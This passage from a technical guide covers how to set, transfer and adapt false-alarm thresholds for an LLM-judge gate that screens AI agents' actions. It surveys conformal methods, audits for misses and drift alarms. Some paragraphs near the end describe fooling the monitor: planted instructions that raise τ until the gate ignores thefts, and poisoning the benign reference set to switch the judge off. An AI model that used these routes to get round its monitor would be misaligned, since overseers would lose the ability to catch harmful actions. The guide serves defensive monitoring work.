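None of this research tested a judge that states its confidence. A probe reads internal values that shift whenever training changes the model, while a judge writes a number that may stay at 0.95 through several updates or jump to 0.99 in one. A judge still needs to be checked after an update, because Hsiao's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 showed that stated confidence can also shift between versions. However, the probe study's figures of 91.8% and ten cells out of 18 may not apply to judges.

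### Carrying over the threshold's rank

An operator without a benign reference set can use unlabelled traffic. If 14 of 1,000 recent actions scored at or above the old threshold, the new threshold goes just low enough to admit the 14 highest scores from the new judge. This method, *rank transfer*, keeps the total share of flagged actions constant. Let π be the share of attacks in the traffic and "catch rate" the share of attacks that the guard flags:

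**share flagged = π · catch rate + (1 − π) · FPR**

Rank transfer works well if π is the same before and after the judge changes. Shire and Kim tested it on traffic with 1% harmful prompts, and the FPR was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

Keeping the share of flagged prompts fixed fails when the mix of harmful and benign prompts changes, and it leaves the guard weakest during a wave of attacks. With ten harmful prompts per 1,000, a 1% false-alarm target and a 40% catch rate, the guard flags about ten benign prompts and four harmful ones. If new traffic contains 50 harmful prompts per 1,000, most of those 14 flags go to harmful prompts, and the threshold ends up so high that the other harmful prompts get through. In the study, a rise from 1% to 5% harmful prompts cut the catch rate to between 21% and 23% on the main dataset. When 25% of prompts were harmful, the probe caught at most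 5% of them.

An operator who plans a switch can avoid this by running both judges on the same actions, which keeps the mix identical. If attacks are also rare, two gates with equal flag rates have nearly equal FPRs. For example, if one action in 1,000 is an attack and each gate flags 0.9% of actions, both FPRs must be between about 0.8% and 0.9%.

Rank transfer still carries over any error in the old threshold, and it requires scores from the old judge, which the provider may already have shut down. Judges can also give round scores, so the 14th-highest score may be one of 40 at exactly 0.95, and no threshold can then separate the top 14 from the rest. Rank transfer is therefore better as a stopgap or a cross-check than as a replacement for the benign set.

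### Berlin's fixed scale for every release

A guard may have several cut-offs, for example one for review and another for blocking, and other programs may depend on them. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a method from Cisco for security detectors that teams retrain constantly. Instead of publishing new thresholds with each release, the team refits a map from the detector's raw score to a fixed scale on which every value stands for a particular FPR:

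| Threshold on the fixed scale | FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |

To build the map, the team scores a large benign set with the new detector and sorts the scores. The rank of each score gives the FPR that a threshold at that score would produce. The map interpolates between these points and converts each FPR to the fixed scale. A program can then keep blocking at 0.50 through every release, although the raw threshold changes each time. Unlike the probability maps described earlier, this one uses only benign cases, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

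Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud. With a map fitted on 59,706 legitimate transactions, the FPR on 139,315 others was 1.02% at the 1% setting and 0.1005% at the 0.1% setting. At the 0.01% setting, only 13 transactions were above the threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. The map was accurate on new data from the same source, but Berlin never retrained the detector and so did not test the map across releases.

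The method also needs a lot of data. To measure an FPR of p to within a relative error of r, Berlin gives the rule:

**n ≈ 4 / (r² · p)**

Measuring a 1% rate to within half its value takes 1,600 benign cases, and measuring a 0.1% rate to within a quarter takes 64,000. A small detector can score 64,000 cases in seconds, but a language-model judge would need a paid call for each one.

Tied scores from a judge would also be a problem, because Berlin's map averages their positions. In the example with 24 benign actions at 0.95 or above, 20 of them exactly at 0.95, the map would place 0.95 at an FPR of a little over 1%, although a threshold there gives 2.4%. A program with a 1.5% limit would then flag the whole tied group and exceed that limit. An operator who wants a fixed scale for a judge should assign each tied score the highest FPR in its group.

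### A routine for switching provider

The steps below assume that the operator has stored benign and dangerous actions, not just their old scores, along with the context the judge needs, such as the user's request and the owner of the destination.

1. **Pin the new judge.** Use the most specific model ID on offer, and set the reasoning effort and temperature explicitly where the provider allows it. Record these with the host, the prompt and the confidence format, and log the model version that each response names.
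2. **Update the reference set.** Run the current rules over the stored actions and keep those that the rules allow. Add recent benign actions if the agents' work has changed. Then recompute the judge's share of the false-alarm cap.
3. **Write down the pass marks.** Decide on the limit for false alarms and the smallest acceptable share of recovered attacks before looking at any results.
4. **Score the benign actions and choose τ.** Use the production prompt and settings, and check how many scores are tied near the threshold.
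5. **Score the dangerous actions at the new τ.** Count the actions whose correct verdict is warn separately, and look at false alarms for each kind of work.
6. **Run both judges on live traffic.** Let the old gate make the decisions while the new one only records its verdicts. People then label the actions on which the two gates disagree, without seeing which judge flagged them. Actions on which the gates agree add equally to both error rates, so the disagreements are enough to show which gate raises more false alarms.
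7. **Switch the judge and τ together.** If the configuration stores them separately, a partial update could pair the new judge with the old threshold. Keep the old pair ready until its provider retires it.
8. **Repeat the count.** Run part of the benign set every week and after every change in the table at the start of this section.

An invented example shows why steps 4 and 5 belong together. The cap is 3% and the rules use 2.13%, so the judge may add 0.89%. With 1,000 benign actions, the conformal rule permits seven false alarms. The operator also requires the judge to catch at least two-thirds of 50 dangerous actions that the rules miss, or at least 34.

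| | Old judge, τ = 0.80 | New judge, τ = 0.80 | New judge, τ = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 1,000 benign actions | 6 | 41 | 7 |
| Dangerous actions caught, of 50 | 40 | 46 | 38 |

At the old threshold, the new judge seems better on attacks alone, but the total FPR would be about 6%, twice the cap. With the threshold at 0.93, it meets both pass marks and catches two fewer attacks than the old judge, a difference too small to mean much with 50 cases.

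If a provider withdraws the old judge before the operator has finished, the gate has no tested threshold. Until a new one is ready, the operator can set τ above 1 and rely on the rules alone, or have the gate send all of the new judge's flags to a person for review. Review keeps the judge's protection but causes more interruptions. The judge in this example flags only a few per cent of benign actions, so a few days of review would probably be manageable. A judge that flags a fifth of them, as GPT-5.5 did on Yang's 630 actions, would soon overwhelm the reviewers.

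## Adjusting the threshold from live traffic

Traffic can change on any day, for example when a new team starts using the agents, so an operator who resets τ only after planned changes will react late. People already review many of the gate's flags, and their decisions show which were false alarms. The operator can use these decisions to adjust τ slightly after every action.

### Up after a false alarm, down otherwise

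Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that adjusts the error rate a threshold aims for after every prediction, then reads the threshold off recent scores. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, give a version that moves the threshold directly, which is simpler for a gate:

**new τ = old τ + η · (e − α)**

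Here α is the target for the added false-positive rate and η is the step size. After each action that the rules allow, e is 1 if the judge raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise.

With a 1% target and η at 0.05, a false alarm raises τ by 0.0495 and any other action lowers it by 0.0005. It takes 99 steps down to cancel one step up, so τ stays level only if one action in 100 is a false alarm. Here is an invented run of 400 benign actions:

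| Stretch | False alarms | Other actions | τ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.800 |
| First 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.800 |
| Next 50 | 3 | 47 | 0.925 |
| Last 250 | 0 | 250 | 0.800 |

The gate raised four false alarms in 400 actions, exactly 1%. This follows from adding up the updates. Over T actions:

**average false-alarm rate − α = (final τ − starting τ) / (η · T)**

τ can't rise much above 1, because a gate with τ above 1 accepts no flags, and τ then starts to fall. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as T grows. If τ starts at 0.80, the average rate is at most 2% over the first 500 benign actions and 1.1% over the first 5,000. This holds however much the traffic or the judge changes, as long as the labels are right. The guarantees in the earlier sections all assumed that new cases resemble old ones.

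However, the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate. In the middle stretch of the run, the rate was 6%. A gate that accepted every flag for a while and then accepted none could meet the target. The guarantee also doesn't cover misses.

Tied scores make this worse. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.95 gave a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, and any higher threshold gave 0.4%. To average 1%, τ has to be at or below 0.95 for about 30% of actions and above it for the rest. The gate would then stop a theft with a score of exactly 0.95 on some attempts and let it through on others.

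τ also needs a lower limit. If the judge flags fewer than 1% of benign actions even with no gate, τ keeps falling below zero. From −1, it would take at least 37 false alarms to get back to 0.80 after the judge changed.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a 10% error target. They examined 12 stocks and highlighted four where a fixed threshold clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12, and on those four its two-year error rates varied no more than chance would explain.

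Kotte tried the method on language models that extract names and answer questions. When the data followed their original order, a fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 15 of 25 tests, while the adaptive threshold did so in one. But when Kotte moved the threshold to a different dataset, the adaptive method exceeded the limit as often as the fixed one at all seven step sizes. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new cases, and the limit was 10%.

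The right step size depends on the target. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. With that step and a 1% target, each false alarm would lower the rate their version aims for by half a percentage point. Three false alarms in quick succession would take that rate below zero, and the gate would discard every flag for about the next hundred actions. A smaller step avoids this but adjusts the threshold more slowly. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later method that adapts to the size of the change, which doesn't have to be known in advance.

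### Misses stay hidden

Reviewers see only the actions that an escalate-only gate flags, so they find its false alarms but not its misses. A theft that the gate allows looks like any other upload. The update rule still works, because an allowed action is never a false alarm, but it cannot respond to misses.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) describes a rule for one-sided feedback that moves the threshold only when the system acts on a prediction and receives the true label. A gate that copied this rule would adjust τ to keep a fixed share of wrong flags among those it accepts. In traffic where nearly all flags are false alarms, τ would climb until the gate accepted nothing, then stay there because there would be no more accepted flags to review.

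People have to audit a random sample of allowed actions to find the dangerous ones that the guard missed. If 1 in 1,000 allowed actions is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 will contain three on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. An operator who finds exactly three can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per 1,000. At $5 per review, the sample costs $15,000.

The rate may well be much lower than 1 in 1,000. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous before any check and the guard misses 0.9% of those, as gated Sonnet did on Yang's 630 actions, only about one allowed action in 100,000 is dangerous. Finding three dangerous actions would take more than 300,000 audits.

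An operator can get more from audits by concentrating on flags that the gate discarded, as long as every action has a known chance of selection. For example, reviewers could check half of the discarded flags and 1% of the actions that the judge allowed. Each miss in the first group then counts as two, and each miss in the second as 100. Two misses in the first group and one in the second give an estimate of 104 misses, but 100 of those come from a single case.

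Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, use random checks to choose the threshold itself. Their test monitor assigns prompts to one safe class or 13 kinds of risk, and lists several classes when its confidence is low. It sends about 5% of prompts, chosen at random, to a labeller and gets no feedback on the rest. It uses the labels to favour the better-performing of 32 candidate thresholds. At similar accuracy, its lists were only somewhat longer than those from adaptive conformal inference, which was given the label for every prompt.

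The guarantee is too weak for a gate, though. With 32 thresholds and the 8,584 ordinary prompts in the test, it allows accuracy to fall 23 percentage points below the chosen level. Reducing that gap to one point would take about 105 million prompts. The guarantee also holds only if attackers don't react to the monitor's decisions. The monitor makes no decision of its own on the prompts it sends for labelling, so a gate that worked this way would hold 5% of all actions for review. That is five times as many interruptions as a 1% cap on false alarms allows. Auditing actions after they have run avoids the interruptions but can't stop a theft.

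### An alarm, an audit and an acceptance test

An operator can wait for signs of a change instead of auditing constantly. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested such a maintenance loop on the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3. They added two small classifiers, one for safe verdicts and one for unsafe ones. These read Llama-Guard-3's internal state, estimate the chance that each verdict is right and reverse verdicts that are probably wrong.

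The alarm needs no labels. It counts how often the estimated chance of being right falls below 50% and below 95%, and it goes off when either count stays above its normal rate. To test it, Sandoval and Topcu mixed in a harm category that the small classifiers hadn't trained on, and raised its share of the traffic from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They did ten runs for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in every run, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic.

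By that point, about 420 items from the new category had arrived, which is far too late for a gate where a single theft matters. The alarm also went off on 14 of the 90 unchanged streams. A simpler monitor, which compares the distribution of scores before and after, also detected all 100 changes. It was slightly slower, at a median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms.

After an alarm, the loop collects labels for 300 items that match the current mix of traffic and retrains the small classifiers on them. It then tests the update on another 300 labelled items. The update passes if the share of unsafe items caught has fallen by no more than five percentage points since before the change, and the share of safe items blocked has risen by no more than five. If the update fails, the loop can collect another 300 labels, up to four times in all, before Llama-Guard-3 itself needs retraining.

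An update passed in 79 of the 100 cases, 64 of them on the first attempt, and the median number of labels used was 600. Of those 79 updates, only 44 caught more unsafe items than the classifiers they replaced, while 27 made no difference and eight caught fewer. Passing the test therefore shows that the guard is still close to its old standard, but does not necessarily show that the update helped.

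The test is also imprecise. With 300 items, the standard error of the catch rate was three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance. In the one case where Sandoval and Topcu retrained Llama-Guard-3, the system that had failed on 300 items passed on 2,820. A five-point tolerance on false alarms is also far too loose for a gate. In that same case, the system blocked 1.9% of safe items before the change, and an update that blocked 6.9% could have passed.

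Repeated updates can lower the standard further. Each accepted update's test result becomes the standard for the next, so three updates in a row could each lose five points and still pass. Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of new attack types, adding each type to the definition of normal traffic after a successful update. Two sequences ended when a new type set off no alarm. By then, attack categories made up 54% of "normal" traffic in one and 43% in the other.

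An operator using a hosted judge can't read the judge's internal state, but can follow the same steps, changing only τ. The original pass marks should stay the same, and there should be enough benign cases to check a 1% limit.

### When the feedback misleads

Reviewers may take days to label a flag. Suppose the gate raises ten false alarms in 1,000 actions and the labels arrive only at the end. With η at 0.05, the other 990 actions will by then have lowered τ from 0.80 to about 0.31, and the gate will have been accepting many more flags. The operator should delay the downward steps until reviewers have labelled the flags from that period.

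In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried to adapt to new traffic without labels by giving more weight to stored cases that resemble current ones. For three of the four classifiers, all the weights fell to the minimum allowed, so the correction had no effect, and no warning appeared. Simplifying the classifiers' internal data before computing the weights helped on the one kind of traffic change where Leong tested it.

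The judge's verdict can also influence reviewers' labels. If reviewers see a confident "block" and accept half of the judge's false alarms as real attacks, the update rule counts only the other half, so the true false-alarm rate settles at 2% instead of 1%. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing real attacks as false alarms, which raises τ each time. Wang and colleagues show that mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, but a consistent bias shifts the long-run rate.

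Seasonal work can distort the threshold even with perfect labels. A week of unusual database exports may raise many false alarms and push τ up, leaving the gate too lenient when routine work returns. Drift alarms have a similar problem. Leong's alarm, which compares score distributions, gave 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic until Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

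An overall monitor can also miss a change that affects only one kind of case. In a test on online comments, *DriftGuard* (2026) reports a general drift score of 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30. But the rate of attacks on people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, enough to set off a separate monitor for that harm. An overall monitor on a gate can miss changes in the same way, which is another reason to check each kind of work separately.

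An attacker can exploit the update rule to make the gate more lenient. Suppose planted instructions lead an agent to take four harmless but suspicious actions, and the judge flags each with confidence 0.95. Reviewers correctly label all four as false alarms, and τ rises from 0.80 to 0.998. The gate then discards almost every flag, including those for real thefts, and τ returns to 0.80 only after the agent has taken about 400 more actions.

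Scheduled re-setting has a similar weakness if an attacker can add actions to the benign reference set. The damage depends on the rank of a reference score, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* notes, so it is easy to calculate. With 1,000 actions and seven permitted false alarms, eight planted actions with confidence 1 would push τ above 1 and switch the judge off.

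A guard that learns new rules and precedents, as Yang's does, can correct the same mistake twice. If one false alarm both raises τ and becomes a precedent that makes the judge less confident, the guard may start to miss thefts. The operator should keep τ fixed while the guard adds rules or precedents, then check τ on the stored actions.

### Continuous or scheduled?

Continuous adjustment reacts sooner, but it can hide the problem it corrects. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compared an adaptive threshold with a fixed one on ten-option multiple-choice questions, where the system returned a set of possible answers. After a harmful change in the questions, the set left out the right answer 23.6% of the time with the fixed threshold and 10.2% with the adaptive one. The adaptive threshold stayed close to its 10% target only by returning an average of 8.5 of the ten options, so an operator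 who watched only the error rate would have seen nothing wrong. With a gate, the equivalent warning sign is a change in τ, so the operator should track τ as well as the false-alarm rate.

For most operators, resetting the threshold on a schedule, with an alarm for sudden changes, is probably better than adjusting it continuously. Suppose a gate handles 1,000 benign actions a day with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, so it wrongly flags about ten. An alarm set to go off at more than 20 wrong flags in a day would do so by chance only about once in 600 days. If the false-alarm rate jumped to 4%, the alarm would go off in about half a day, if reviewers label the flags promptly. Continuous adjustment would save only a few hours, and it depends on the same labels.

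Scheduled changes also leave time for review. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guard for AI agents in which each new version is a configuration change that colleagues have to approve. The paper reports that the guard blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and lets through fewer than 2% of harmful ones, although it was tested on direct requests from users and not on agents' tool calls.

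Continuous adjustment makes more sense when traffic changes often and reliable labels arrive within hours. Even then, a person should set its limits:

- **Range.** The lower limit is the lowest τ at which the stored benign actions stay within the false-alarm cap. The upper limit is the highest τ at which the judge still catches the required share of stored dangerous actions. For the new judge in the earlier example, the lower limit is 0.93, and the upper limit might be 0.96. If τ reaches either limit, it stops there and a person investigates.
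- **Step size.** With η at 0.005, one false alarm moves τ by about 0.005, so it takes at least seven to cross that range. A cap of 0.01 on the total change per day gives people time to notice a burst of planted false alarms.
- **Direction.** The program can lower τ by itself, because any extra false alarms will show up in review. A person should approve every increase, because the extra misses will not. If nobody approves an increase for a while, τ can fall only to the lower limit, where the stored benign actions still meet the cap.
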